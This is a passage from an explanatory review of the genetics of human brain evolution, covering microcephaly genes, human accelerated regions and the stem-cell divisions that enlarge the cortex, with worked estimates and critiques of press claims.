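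Anatomy is a bigger problem for the hypothesis than timing. Lee and colleagues report the objection that most brain growth happens before the chewing apparatus forms. Cause and effect may also be reversed, if softer food made strong jaws unnecessary and selection stopped preserving the gene. Evidence from other mammals supports this reading. *Pseudogenes document protracted parallel regression of oral anatomy in myrmecophagous mammals* notes that kangaroos, ruminants and rabbits also lack the protein, and connects its absence to diet. None of these animals developed an unusually large brain.

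### ASPM, MCPH1 and brain size

*ASPM* had a more direct connection to the brain. Damage to both copies of the gene is the most common inherited cause of primary microcephaly, in which the brain is small by birth. The gene's protein helps organize the spindle, the structure that pulls chromosomes apart when a cell divides. Without the protein, cortical stem cells produce too few neurons. Damage to *MCPH1*, also called microcephalin, causes a similar condition.

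In 2004, *Adaptive evolution of ASPM, a major determinant of cerebral cortical size in humans* reported an excess of amino-acid changes over silent ones on the human line, a sign of selection. Another paper that year, *Accelerated Evolution of the ASPM Gene Controlling Brain Size Begins Prior to Human Brain Expansion*, complicated the link to human brains by finding that the gene had begun changing fast before our ancestors' brains grew. Song and colleagues still list *ASPM* among genes with signs of selection, but add that nobody has tested what its human-specific changes do.

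In 2005, Bruce Lahn's group at the University of Chicago went further. After studying DNA from 1,186 adults in 59 populations, the group concluded that one variant of *MCPH1* and one of *ASPM* were still spreading by selection, as Bower reported in *Genes tied to recent brain evolution*. The group estimated that the *MCPH1* variant was about 37,000 years old (margin of error 14,000 to 60,000) and the *ASPM* variant about 5,800 (500 to 14,000). Some commentators connected these dates with the first symbolic art and the first cities, but the margins are far too wide to support that. Both variants are part of the normal variation among healthy people and are not the mutations that cause microcephaly.

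Critics showed that growing populations spread over a large area could produce the same pattern without selection. Yu, Hill and colleagues (2007) compared *ASPM* with many other parts of the genome and found that its variation was not unusual.

The variants also failed to predict brain size or intelligence. A study of 120 brain scans found no link with brain volume. Lahn's own group then tested for a link with intelligence and reported a negative result in *The ongoing adaptive evolution of ASPM and Microcephalin is not explained by increased intelligence* (Mekel-Bobrov, Posthuma and colleagues, 2007). Rushton, Vernon and Bons (2007), in *No evidence that polymorphisms of brain regulator genes…*, found no link with test scores in 644 Canadian adults, or with head size in the 239 whose heads they measured.

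These null results rule out only large effects, but the claim had attracted attention because it suggested a large one. The main Canadian analysis, of 496 people, had a 95 per cent chance of detecting a variant that explained 2 per cent of the variation in scores. For a variant as common as the *ASPM* one, that means about 3 IQ points per copy. Rushton and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as a typical genetic effect. That would be about 0.7 points per copy, and detecting it would take about 20 times as many people.

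### Ape-sized brains and human language

Severe microcephaly offers a rough test of whether language requires a large brain. According to the review *Autosomal recessive primary microcephaly (MCPH)*, some people with the condition have brains no larger than a chimpanzee's or gorilla's, and some of them learn to talk and even to read. *Genetic Primary Microcephalies* (Farcy, Hachour and colleagues, 2023) describes three Canadians with mutations in *CEP152*, another cell-division gene, who could read and attended ordinary classes until age 11, some with adjustments.

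Scans show that people with *ASPM* mutations have about half the normal volume of neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the cortex. If its neurons are packed at normal density, they number about 8 billion, not far above the estimates for a chimpanzee. Forty patients had a mean IQ of 57.5 (range 40 to 82). People who score in that range usually talk and follow spoken instructions, whereas no chimpanzee has learned to hold a conversation. Something other than the number of cortical neurons must therefore account for much of the difference in language.

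Comparing different forms of microcephaly also suggests that organization matters. The table uses figures from Farcy and colleagues, whose head measurements come from larger groups than their IQ scores do.

| Damaged gene | Head circumference (standard deviations below average) | Mean IQ (people tested) |
|---|---|---|
| *CDK5RAP2* | 6.6 | 65 (17) |
| *PCNT* | 8.3 | 65 (17) |
| *WDR62* | 6.5 | 52 (11) |
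| *PLK4* | 11.7 | most cannot speak |

People with *PCNT* mutations have smaller heads than people with *WDR62* mutations but score higher on cognitive tests on average, even though many of them also have strokes. People with *WDR62* mutations usually have a malformed cortex, and in some of them neurons have failed to reach their proper places. The size of the difference in scores is uncertain because so few people have been tested.

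Size still matters a great deal. The average of 57.5 is nearly three standard deviations below the general population's, and few patients with the smallest brains in the table can speak at all. The comparison with apes is also uneven. *ASPM* mutations largely spare the cerebellum, where most of the brain's neurons are, so these patients may have far more neurons than a chimpanzee. They also grow up in human families and have all the human-specific DNA changes outside the damaged gene. Their speech shows that those changes, together with a human upbringing, can support some language in a much smaller cortex.

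We can learn little about ASPM from one high-scoring patient. *Normal early development in siblings with novel compound heterozygous variants in ASPM* (Moriwaki, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2020) describes a sister and brother who scored 93 and 102, but they were 10 and 7 months old when tested, and language delay in this condition may not appear until after the age of three. The same mutation can also affect relatives very differently, as *Large Phenotypic Variation of Individuals from a Family with a Novel ASPM Mutation* reports.

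### A gene that breaks a trait may not have built it

A genetic disorder shows what happens when a working human gene fails. Evolution replaced one working version with another, and the disorder does not show how large the effect of that replacement was, or whether it had any. In *FOXP2*, for example, the KE family's mutation changes amino acid 553, while the evolutionary changes are at 303 and 325. Speech needs a working copy of *FOXP2*, but that does not mean a change in *FOXP2* produced speech.

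A human-specific change in a gene that affects brain size is weak evidence that the change enlarged the brain. Farcy and colleagues think that hundreds of genes can probably cause primary microcephaly when they fail. The typical protein has gained about one amino-acid change on the human line, so many of these genes must have a human-specific change by chance alone.

The direct test is to put the ancestral version of a gene into human cells, or the human version into ape cells, and measure what changes. Later work on *ARHGAP11B*, *NOVA1* and *TKTL1* came closer to this by starting from DNA that is distinctive in humans instead of from a disorder. The failure of the early claims does not rule out a single change with a large effect on cognition, but no such change has been found in any of these four genes.

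## Changed genetic switches: human accelerated regions since 2006

Studies of rare disorders usually identify damaged genes and seldom the DNA that controls them. By 2006, geneticists could use the chimpanzee, mouse and rat genomes to search the whole human genome for places that had hardly changed in other animals but had changed fast on the human line. They called these places human accelerated regions, or HARs. Nearly all lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes, and many work as enhancers.

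### How to find a HAR

Pollard, Salama and colleagues (2006), in *Forces Shaping the Fastest Evolving Regions in the Human Genome*, began by aligning the chimpanzee, mouse and rat genomes. They kept stretches of at least 100 bases in which the three species matched at 96 per cent or more of positions. DNA that differs so little between these species is probably functional. After removing errors, they had 34,498 stretches. They did not use the human genome to choose these stretches, so it could not bias the next step.

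They then estimated how much each stretch should have changed, using a model that gave every branch of the vertebrate family tree its usual share of change in conserved DNA. One adjustable number sped up or slowed down change across the whole tree. A second version of the model added a number that applied only to the human branch. The team compared how probable the observed sequences were under each version, and used the ratio to measure how much better the data fit a human speed-up. They simulated evolution without any speed-up to learn how large this ratio gets by chance. In the real data, 202 stretches passed a threshold at which about one in ten should be a false alarm, and 49 passed a stricter one.

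HAR1 ranked first. It is 118 bases long, and according to *Synthesis, purification and crystallization of a putative critical bulge of HAR1 RNA*, the chimpanzee version differs from the chicken's at only two bases. At that rate, the human line should have gained 0.27 changes since the split from chimpanzees. It gained 18, all of which were fixed in a sample of 24 people. HAR1 is an unusual HAR because it is part of a gene for an RNA molecule that is active in the fetal cortex at seven to nine weeks.

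Most HARs have changed far less than HAR1. If each of the 34,498 stretches were expected to have 0.27 changes, as HAR1 was, the chance of exactly *k* changes would be e^(−0.27) × 0.27^*k*/*k*!. About six stretches would then have four or more changes by chance, and probably none would have five. Five changes can therefore be enough to put a stretch on the list.

A burst of changes could also mean that a stretch of DNA had lost its function and begun to drift. Pollard and colleagues tested this by comparing each HAR with DNA in which changes have little or no effect. A stretch that had lost its function should change no faster than such DNA, but 201 of the 202 HARs had changed faster on the human line, compared with only 33 on the chimpanzee line.

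### Why the lists range from 312 to 3,171

The early searches together found 3,171 HARs, according to Song and colleagues. A later comparison of humans with 240 other mammals found only 312, and one based on newly sequenced primates found 1,674. Each team chose which species had to have similar DNA in a stretch for it to count as conserved, and how much human change counted as fast. A stretch that is stable in primates but variable in other mammals could therefore qualify in one search but not another.

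The longest list of HARs, with 3,171 regions averaging about 260 bases each, covers only 0.03 per cent of the genome. *Machine learning dissection of Human Accelerated Regions in primate neurodevelopment* (Whalen, Inoue and colleagues, 2023) analysed 2,645 HARs. Its percentages imply about 13,000 human–chimpanzee differences in them, or five per HAR, which is fewer than one in 2,000 of the single-base differences between the species. Gadye's University of California, San Francisco, press release, *Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains*, therefore wrongly states that HARs make up a large part of the 1 per cent difference.

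Humans have also lost some conserved DNA sequences. The first search for these deletions found 583. With better genomes, one later search found 10,032 shorter than 31 bases, and another found 930 longer than 50 bases. Song and colleagues report that many of the HARs and deletions tested affect gene activity in neural cells.

Both searches miss new functions that arose in the roughly 95 per cent of the genome that was never conserved. Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2025), in *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions in humans*, searched this DNA for 500-base windows with at least 29 changes on the human line. Such a window would have about three changes at the neutral rate used by Pollard and colleagues. An earlier search of complete genomes, which used a single human genome to represent the species, found 3,268 regions. With eight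 human genome copies, the number fell to 1,596, because many of the apparent species differences were ordinary variation between people. These regions mutate unusually fast, which explains part of their change, but Luo and colleagues still found more fixed changes than the mutation rate predicts, as selection would produce. Some of the regions act as enhancers in developing brain and heart cells.

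By the same definition, chimpanzees have 2,517 fast-changing regions and bonobos 2,403, both more than humans. Kostka, Holloway and Pollard (2018), in *Developmental Loci Harbor Clusters of Accelerated Regions That Evolved Independently in Ape Lineages*, found roughly similar numbers of accelerated conserved stretches in five apes, including humans. Therefore, if HARs explain what is unusual about human minds, the explanation has to come from what particular changes did, not from the number of regions.

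### Testing thousands of switches

Researchers first tested HARs one at a time by joining each to a marker gene in a mouse or fish embryo and seeing where the marker appeared. *Enhancer Function and Evolutionary Roles of Human Accelerated Regions* (Whalen and Pollard, 2022) counts 74 HARs tested this way. Fifty were active in at least one tissue, 19 of them in the brain. Researchers had tested both the human and chimpanzee versions of 27 of the active HARs, and for nine of these the two versions gave visibly different patterns.

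A massively parallel reporter assay tests thousands of sequences in one experiment. Researchers attach each sequence to a marker gene with its own DNA barcode and put them all into cells. A strong enhancer makes the cell copy its barcode into RNA more often. Researchers divide each barcode's RNA count by its DNA count to correct for some sequences entering more cells than others. The human and chimpanzee versions go into the same dish, so any difference in their activity must come from the sequence or from measurement error.

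Three such screens compared human and chimpanzee HARs in neural cells. The table uses the figures Whalen and Pollard collected, with the percentages made comparable.

| Screen | HARs tested | Active | Active HARs that differ by species | Active and different, as a share of all tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girskis and colleagues | 3,132 | 49% | 61% | 30% |
| Uebbing and colleagues | 1,363 | 12% | 28% | 3% |
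| Whalen and colleagues | 714 | 41% | 54% | 22% |

The last column varies ninefold, partly because the teams used different cells, delivery methods and statistical cut-offs. The 441 HARs that all three screens tested are more informative. Of these, 113 were active in at least two screens, 37 differed between the species in at least two, and four differed in all three. If the same proportion as the 37 held for all 3,171 HARs, about 270 would be switches whose activity in neural cells has changed.

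That figure could be too high or too low. The assay takes a sequence out of its normal surroundings, where the packing of the DNA might keep it inactive, so it can detect activity that never occurs in a brain. It can also miss enhancers, because some of the tested pieces are only about 100 bases long, too short to include everything an enhancer needs. A HAR that works in another tissue, or for one week in another cell type, can also look inactive. The assay does not show which gene a HAR controls.

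Whalen and colleagues ran their screen in neural progenitors (cells that produce neurons and supporting cells) grown from two humans and two chimpanzees. A given sequence was almost equally active in either species' cells, so the differences between the human and chimpanzee versions came mainly from changes in the HARs, not from the proteins around them. Of the 159 HARs that differed, the human version was weaker than the chimpanzee version in 89 and stronger in 70.

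The same paper gives a reason not to equate the number of DNA changes with the number of changes in function. Using a machine-learning model, Whalen and colleagues predicted that 43 per cent of HARs contain both changes that raise enhancer activity and changes that lower it, counting only effects larger than those of an average common variant. For activity in the brain, the figure was 14 per cent. If selection had repeatedly favoured a weaker enhancer, each change should have lowered its activity a little. Whalen and colleagues suggest that an early change often had a large effect and that later ones brought activity back towards its old level.

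One HAR, 2xHAR.170, has three human changes, and the team tested every combination of old and new bases in cells. On their own, two of the changes lowered activity and the third raised it, but one of the two that lowered activity also strengthened the effect of the third. Not everyone carries the third change, so people differ in how active this enhancer is. The team found opposing effects in all three HARs it tested this way, but the 43 per cent figure is a prediction from a model that only loosely matched the cell measurements.

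### Which genes the switches control

An enhancer may lie far from its gene along the chromosome and reach it because the DNA folds into a loop. *Resolving the three-dimensional interactome of human accelerated regions* (Pal, Noble and colleagues, 2025) mapped such contacts in human and chimpanzee neural stem cells and linked 1,590 HARs to 2,963 genes that they touch in both species. Many of these shared targets are active in outer radial glia. They include more genes for brain development than chance would predict, and more genes whose activity differs between the two species' cells. Targets found in only one species showed neither pattern. HARs thus seem to have changed the activity of genes they already controlled, and seldom to have acquired new targets.

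The 2,963 genes are best read as candidates, because contact with an enhancer does not prove that the enhancer controls the gene. In human stem cells, the enhancer HAR123 touches several genes, including a pair of small regulatory RNAs. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* (Tan, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither RNA became less active when HAR123 was deleted. The study could confirm only three targets, one of them the neighbouring gene *HIC1*.

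### HARE5 and HAR1984

HARE5 is an enhancer of *FZD8*, a gene for a receptor in the WNT pathway, through which cells signal to one another during development. Debra Silver's laboratory at Duke University first tested it in mice in 2015, using either the human or the chimpanzee version to drive an added copy of the mouse gene. Duke Today's *Evolving a Bigger Brain With Human DNA* (2015) reported that brains with the human version were 12 per cent larger by the end of pregnancy. The review *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* notes that the experiment did not control for where the added DNA landed in the genome, which can affect how active it is.

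The laboratory's next experiment, reported in *A human-specific enhancer fine-tunes radial glia potency and corticogenesis* (Liu, Mosti and colleagues, 2025), avoided this problem by editing the mouse genome so that human HARE5 controlled the mouse's own gene. The mice grew a larger cortex with more excitatory neurons. Early in development, their radial glia more often divided to make more radial glia, and later these cells produced more neurons. Activity in different areas of the adult cortex was more independent. In edited human and chimpanzee neural progenitors and brain organoids, four human-specific changes strengthened the enhancer and increased cell division by amplifying the WNT signal.

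The edited mice had brains 6.5 per cent larger than normal, according to the news site The Debrief. The average human braincase is 3.3 times the size of a chimpanzee's. If each change multiplied brain size by 1.065, it would take 19 changes to produce that difference, since 1.065^19 is about 3.3. This calculation gives only a rough sense of scale, because the mouse result compares a human enhancer with a mouse one, and the same change could have a larger effect in a human fetus, whose stem cells divide for much longer.

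The same laboratory has since tested HAR1984 more rigorously by swapping the human and chimpanzee versions in both directions (Mosti, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Species-specific chromatin architecture and neurogenesis mediated by a human enhancer*). Chimpanzee organoids with the human version contained more progenitors and neurons, and human organoids with the chimpanzee version contained fewer. Mice with the human version had a thicker cortex, with folds in places, although a mouse cortex is normally smooth. The human sequence strengthens DNA loops that connect the enhancer to two genes, *ETV5* and *TRA2B*. The ETV5 protein binds back to the enhancer at a site that only humans have, and so affects the enhancer's activity.

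Swapping the human and ape versions in both directions answers much of the objection raised against *FOXP2* and *ASPM*, because it compares working human DNA with working ape DNA in each species' cells. The evidence would be stronger still if a laboratory other than Silver's repeated the results.

### HAR123, HAR202 and neurite growth

HAR123 is an enhancer 442 bases long, with nine differences between humans and chimpanzees. When Tan and colleagues deleted it from human embryonic stem cells, the cells formed neural progenitors poorly. Increasing *HIC1* activity repaired the defect. When they instead replaced the human enhancer with the chimpanzee or mouse version, the cells formed progenitors, though many lagged behind at earlier stages. At one early stage, deleting the enhancer changed the activity of 1,854 genes. Only 68 of these also changed activity when the cells had the chimpanzee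 or mouse version, so most of what HAR123 does is much older than the human line.

The human changes in this region may have affected where it is active. The human version was active in the forebrain in five of nine mouse embryos and the chimpanzee version in one of ten, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The two versions had been equally strong in a reporter test in stem cells, but a test in a single cell type can miss differences that appear in other tissues.

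The team also deleted HAR123 from mice. In two tests with 16 mice per group, these mice learned a task as well as their littermates but did worse at relearning it when the cue moved. They performed normally in most other tests. Tan and colleagues interpret the result as a loss of cognitive flexibility. But the mice had no version of HAR123, so the experiment does not show that the human version makes any animal more flexible than the chimpanzee version does.

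Cui, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative characterization of human accelerated regions in neurons*, silenced 20 HARs in neurons grown from human and chimpanzee stem cells and measured which genes changed in activity. The human changes in HAR202 alter how several transcription factors attach to it, which reduces the activity of *NPAS3*, a gene associated with brain development and schizophrenia. The study's best-known result concerns another enhancer, HAR26;2xHAR.178. By editing single bases, the team linked one of its variants to higher activity of the gene *SOCS2* and more growth of neurites (the projections that become axons and dendrites) in human neurons. Gadye adds that chimpanzee neurons usually grew one or two neurites and human neurons several, and that chimpanzee neurons given human HARs grew extra ones. More neurites in a dish could lead to richer connections in a brain,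 but nobody has shown that they do.

### Biased repair and backup enhancers

When the body makes eggs and sperm, matching chromosomes pair up and exchange pieces. Where the two copies differ, the cell may have to repair a mismatch, and the repair slightly favours G and C over A and T. A parent with one copy of each version therefore passes on the G or C version more than half the time. Over many generations, that version can spread through a whole species even if it is useless or mildly harmful, which looks much like selection.

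HAR1 fits this explanation well, because all 18 of its changes turned an A or T into a G or C. If half of all changes went in that direction, 18 in a row would happen about once in 262,000 tries. *A Model-Based Analysis of GC-Biased Gene Conversion in the Human and Chimpanzee Genomes* identified DNA shaped by biased repair and found that it overlaps 13 of the original 202 HARs, including the top three. The most famous HARs are therefore among the weakest evidence of selection. Biased repair is less of a problem further down the list. Whalen and colleagues estimate that about 20 per cent of HARs fit its pattern, and they consider most of the others products of selection. Fast mutation doesn't explain HARs well either, since Luo and colleagues found that they mutate at the ordinary rate. Even a change that spread through biased repair may affect the brain.

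Several enhancers may control the same gene and compensate for one another, so losing one can make no visible difference. Tan and colleagues cite an enhancer of *EN1* that overlaps a HAR and promotes sweat-gland growth. Mice without this enhancer had no detectable sweat-gland defect. *NPAS3* has at least 11 HARs that work as enhancers in animal tests, so deleting them one at a time could miss their joint effect.

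*Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* notes that if many adaptive changes outside genes each shift a trait only slightly, most experiments are too small to detect their effects. HARE5 may have become well known partly because its effect is unusually large.

Few HARs have a demonstrated effect on a whole trait. In 2022, Whalen and Pollard named four with the closest connections to human traits. Only HARE5 was tied to brain size; the others were linked to limbs, sweat glands and male-typical behaviour. HAR1984 can now be added to the list, as can HAR123 if the effect of deleting a HAR counts as evidence. Experiments with human HARE5 and HAR1984 showed changes in brain growth and structure but did not show better learning or memory.

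### How far King and Wilson were right

The first HAR search supports King and Wilson's view that changes in gene control matter more than changes in proteins. Of the 34,498 conserved stretches, 19.6 per cent overlapped protein-coding DNA. If coding and non-coding DNA were equally likely to evolve faster, about 40 of the 202 HARs should have overlapped it too, but only three did. The search was biased against protein changes, because it looked for clusters of changes and would miss a single amino acid change with a large effect. But later work on the HARs' target genes also fits King and Wilson's view, since it found old genes whose activity had changed.

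HARs give much less support to the pair's other suggestion, that a small number of regulatory mutations might be enough. The screens suggest hundreds of altered switches in neural cells alone, and the largest well-measured effect on brain size in a mouse is a few per cent. But researchers have measured the effects of no more than a handful of these switches on a developing brain, so a few could still account for most of the difference.

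## How the human cortex makes more neurons, 2010 to 2026

HARE5 and HAR1984 both enlarge the cortex by changing how its stem cells divide. The number of such changes needed to produce a human-sized cortex depends on how much a small shift in those divisions alters the final number of neurons.

### The arithmetic of division

A stem cell can divide symmetrically, into two stem cells, or asymmetrically, into one stem cell and one cell that becomes a neuron. If 1,000 stem cells each divide asymmetrically 20 times, they produce 20,000 neurons. If every stem cell first goes through *k* extra symmetric rounds, the number of stem cells and the number of neurons they produce both grow by a factor of 2^*k*. Adding *k* asymmetric rounds instead yields only another 1,000*k* neurons.

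| Extra rounds | Neurons if the extra rounds are symmetric | Neurons if the extra rounds are asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 40,000 | 21,000 |
| 2 | 80,000 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 160,000 | 23,000 |

Namba and Huttner (2024), in *What Makes Us Human*, estimate that humans have about 2.7 times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. One extra round of symmetric stem cell division would double the number of neurons, and two would quadruple it, so the difference falls between one and two extra rounds. If the extra rounds were all asymmetric, each stem cell in the example would have to divide 34 more times.

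Real stem cells switch from symmetric to asymmetric division at different times. If a share *p* of them divides symmetrically in a given round and the rest asymmetrically, the pool grows by a factor of 1 + *p*. Over 20 rounds, raising *p* from 0.8 to 0.9 makes the final pool (1.9/1.8)^20, or about 2.9, times as large. Nobody has measured these shares in a human or chimpanzee embryo, but by this arithmetic a modest increase in *p* could produce the whole difference in neuron number.

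### Rakic's radial units

In 1988, the neuroscientist Pasko Rakic proposed that each founding stem cell on the inner surface of the cortical wall gives rise to one column of the cortex. New neurons move outward along a fibre that spans the wall and stack up above where they formed. Rakic called the stem cell and its column a radial unit.

In this hypothesis, early symmetric divisions widen the cortex by adding columns, and later asymmetric divisions thicken it by adding neurons to each column. That would explain why the human cortex has roughly a thousand times the surface area of a mouse's but is only two or three times as thick.

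The cortex's founder cells start out as neuroepithelial cells, the brain's first stem cells, and become radial glia around the time neurogenesis begins. Namba and Huttner explain that the later this change happens, the more founder cells there are. Organoid studies suggest that the change, which the gene *ZEB2* helps drive, happens later in humans than in chimpanzees and gorillas.

### Outer radial glia

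Namba and Huttner attribute the crowding of radial glia at the inner surface to the cilium, a tiny hair-like structure on the inner end of each cell. The cilium anchors the centrosomes, which organize the spindle, so the cell has to divide at that surface. Cells that detach and move outward lose this anchor.

In 2010, two teams described outer radial glia in human fetal tissue: David Hansen, Arnold Kriegstein and colleagues in San Francisco, and Simone Fietz, Wieland Huttner and colleagues in Dresden. These cells lie in a thick zone well outside the original stem-cell layer. They keep the fibre that runs towards the outside of the brain but no longer touch the inner surface.

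Hansen's team filmed outer radial glial cells dividing. Just before a division, the cell body jumps outward along its fibre. One daughter can then remain an outer radial glial cell while the other becomes an intermediate progenitor, a cell that divides further before its descendants turn into neurons. An intermediate progenitor yields two neurons after one round of division, four after two rounds and eight after three. An extra round at this late stage can therefore multiply the output as much as an extra round among the founder cells.

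Late divisions can also widen the cortex, which Rakic's original scheme did not allow for. The fibres of outer radial glia give migrating neurons more routes and spread them over a larger area than that of the inner surface. Many researchers think the outer sheet folds because it grows faster than the tissue beneath it. The review *Neocortex Folding in Primates up to Human* considers the migration of neurons as well as their production, so the number of stem cells alone is unlikely to predict folding.

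Outer radial glia are especially important for the upper layers. Vanderhaeghen and Polleux report that upper-layer pyramidal neurons make up more than 40 per cent of neurons in the human cortex and about 25 per cent in the mouse, with other primates in between. This shift accounts for little of the growth in the total number of neurons. In a cortex with 25 upper-layer neurons and 75 others, doubling the upper-layer neurons would raise their share to 40 per cent but increase the total by only a quarter. Most of the increase must come from divisions that add neurons to every layer.

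Other mammals also have outer radial glia. Fietz's team found them in ferrets, and monkeys have many. Namba and Huttner report that outer radial glia make up about half of the dividing cells outside the original stem-cell layer in the ferret, whereas in the mouse more than 90 per cent of those cells are intermediate progenitors. The marmoset, a small monkey, has plenty of outer radial glia but an almost smooth cortex, so having these cells does not guarantee folds.

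Humans may instead have more outer radial glia, or ones that keep dividing for longer. In experiments, *ARHGAP11B* and *NOTCH2NL*, genes found only in the human lineage, increase the number of cortical stem and progenitor cells. The outer radial glia themselves may also differ. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* compared these cells in gorilla, chimpanzee and human organoids and found that the human ones differed in the activity of genes and enhancers that control cell shape. Two of these genes, *FAM107A* and *CNGA3*, help give the human cells their more elaborate shape. It is not yet clear how many neurons, if any, this adds.

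### How long neurogenesis lasts

A longer period of neurogenesis leaves time for more divisions. Namba and Huttner place its early, middle and late stages at weeks 11, 17 and 24 of human pregnancy, a span of 13 weeks, and at days 12.5, 14.5 and 16.5 in the mouse, a span of four days. David Kornack and Rakic reported in 1998 that the whole period lasts about six days in the mouse and 60 in the macaque.

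The table compares these times with neuron counts from Vanderhaeghen and Polleux, and includes the higher chimpanzee estimate from Tynianskaia and Heide. The last column gives the number of doublings between each species' neuron count and the human count.

| Species | Length of neurogenesis | Cortical neurons | Doublings needed to reach 16 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | about 6 days | 14 million | 10.2 |
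| Macaque | about 60 days | 1.7 billion | 3.2 |
| Chimpanzee | not measured | 6 to 7.4 billion | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Human | more than 90 days | 16 billion | 0 |

The length of neurogenesis is a poor measure of how many times stem cells divide, because primate stem cells divide more slowly than those of mice. Kornack and Rakic estimated 11 rounds of division during neurogenesis in the mouse and at least 28 in the macaque, about two and a half times as many, although neurogenesis lasts ten times as long in the macaque. A macaque round took about two days on average. If human founder cells divide at a similar speed, delaying the start of neurogenesis by two days would allow them to double once more. A faster cell cycle could add a doubling without any delay.

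In rats, signalling through the WNT pathway stays active for longer than in mice and extends the production of deep-layer neurons, according to EurekAlert!'s *Species-specific brain evolution driven by the temporal regulation of neuron production* (2026). This gives rats a thicker deep layer. The timing of an extension helps determine which neurons a brain gains, as well as how many.

Researchers have not followed neurogenesis from start to finish in chimpanzee fetuses, because the tissue is almost impossible to obtain. Ultrasound scans offer a partial substitute. In 2012, Tomoko Sakai's team in Japan reported that a chimpanzee's brain has only about half the volume of a human's by week 16 of pregnancy. In humans, that is close to the middle of neurogenesis, so much of the size difference seems to arise early, as we would expect if humans started with a larger pool of founder cells. But brain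 volume also includes cells other than neurons, and the scans cannot distinguish a larger founder pool from faster cell division.

### A switch that all primates share

In a 2026 study in *Science Advances*, Pei-Shan Hou, Hung-Chih Kuo, Fumio Matsuzaki and colleagues in Taiwan and Japan identified part of the control system for outer radial glia. They studied *DACH1*, an old gene with a counterpart even in fruit flies, and found an enhancer near it. The enhancer, described in *A 310-Base-Pair Switch in Primate Brain Evolution* (Anthropology & Primatology, 2026), is 310 bases long and contains a binding site for the transcription factor LHX2. The site is complete in primates but incomplete or missing in the other vertebrates the team compared.

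When the team deleted the enhancer from human and rhesus monkey stem cells, the organoids grown from them contained fewer cells with HOPX, a protein that marks outer radial glia. The other main groups of progenitors hardly changed, according to the Russian news report *Почему человеческий мозг стал таким большим?* (Antipov, 2026). Adding about 500 bases of the human sequence to developing mouse brains had the opposite effect.

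In another experiment in the study, the team put the human *DACH1* gene itself into embryonic mouse brains and filmed the stem cells for 48 hours. Of 192 daughter cells, 28 (14.6 per cent) became outer radial glia, compared with 5 of 120 (4.2 per cent) in control brains. If each cell counts as independent, the data are consistent with a 1.4-fold to 9-fold increase. The real uncertainty is larger, because the cells came in pairs of sisters from only three experiments with the added gene and two without it. The result is also weak evidence of the enhancer's strength, since adding a gene can raise its activity far more than the enhancer does.

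According to Antipov, DACH1 may work by suppressing a small RNA that interferes with genes needed for normal cell division. More *DACH1* activity also produced more of the neurons that connect the two halves of the brain.

Chimpanzees, as primates, also have the LHX2 site, so it cannot explain why humans have more cortical neurons than they do. The site arose much earlier in brain evolution and is not a human-specific change. Antipov's article has a headline about why the human brain became so large, but Antipov acknowledges in the text that this switch does not answer that question. A later change in humans could still have altered how strongly the same enhancer works, but the reported experiments do not identify one.

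### One changed base near an ancient gene

Another 2026 study, in *Nature Genetics*, did find a difference between humans and chimpanzees. Shi Lei's team at the Kunming Institute of Zoology compared gene activity in the embryonic cortex of several mammals and picked out *CCNB1IP1*. Zhao (2026) reports in *科学家揭示灵长类大脑皮层扩张分子机制* that the gene is about as active in marmosets as in tree shrews, which are close relatives of primates. It is more active in macaques and most active in humans. The trend follows brain weight and folding, but with so few species, many other genes could show a similar pattern by chance.

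The stronger evidence concerns one position in a nearby regulatory sequence, where humans have a G and chimpanzees and other primates have an A. Changing the human G to A weakened the sequence, and the reverse change in the chimpanzee sequence strengthened it. The difference affects how well two transcription factors bind. It can account for only the last step of the trend, because macaques, which lack the human base, already have more *CCNB1IP1* activity than marmosets.

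The gene's protein marks a regulator of the cell cycle for destruction. Progenitors then spend less time preparing to divide, so they can divide more times in the same period. When the team made mouse stem cells produce the human version of the gene, the mice gained upper-layer neurons, and some developed cortical folds. But this experiment tested the gene's activity in mice, not the effect of the single-base change. Nobody has shown how many neurons a chimpanzee would gain from the G, or how many a human would lose without it.

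News reports disagree about how the mice behaved. China Daily's *Scientists reveal mechanism behind evolution of brain folds regulated by ancient gene* (2026) reports that they had better learning and memory. Zhao, whose reading is safer, mentions only differences on some tasks and says the effect on cognition needs more study.

Both discoveries involve changes in how old genes are controlled, as did an earlier mouse experiment with the transcription factor PAX6. Human progenitors make this protein for longer than mouse progenitors do. When researchers sustained it in mouse progenitors, the cells behaved more like primate progenitors and produced more neurons, according to Max Planck Society's *Switching mouse neural stem cells to a primate-like behaviour*. Mice evidently already have much of the machinery for making more neurons, and it responds when the timing and strength of a single gene's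 activity change.

### Few changes for size, perhaps more for function

The difference in neuron number between humans and chimpanzees could therefore have one genetic cause or many, and neuron counts alone are not enough to tell which. In the 20-round example, one mutation might raise the share of symmetric divisions from 80 to 90 per cent, or 20 mutations might each raise it by half a percentage point. A half-point rise would enlarge the pool by nearly 6 per cent, close to the 6.5 per cent increase in brain size that HARE5 produced in mice.

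Neuron counts are also a poor guide to what a brain can do. Vanderhaeghen and Polleux give counts of 31 million neocortical neurons for the rat and 14 million for the mouse, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio between humans and chimpanzees is about the same if the higher chimpanzee count is right, yet no difference between rats and mice is comparable to the one language makes between humans and apes. The absolute increase may matter more than the ratio, since nine billion extra neurons may support abilities that 17 million cannot, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because people with *ASPM* mutations can talk with perhaps half the usual number of cortical neurons.

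Tynianskaia and Heide say that the distance between neurons and the speed of their signals also influence intelligence. The human cortex is also more finely divided, with more than 150 distinct areas compared with about 20 in the mouse. Many of the additional areas combine information from several senses or help with planning. Extra rounds of cell division can supply the cells for such areas, but Vanderhaeghen and Polleux say that how the areas diversified remains largely unknown.

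## Genes duplicated only in humans, 2010 to 2026

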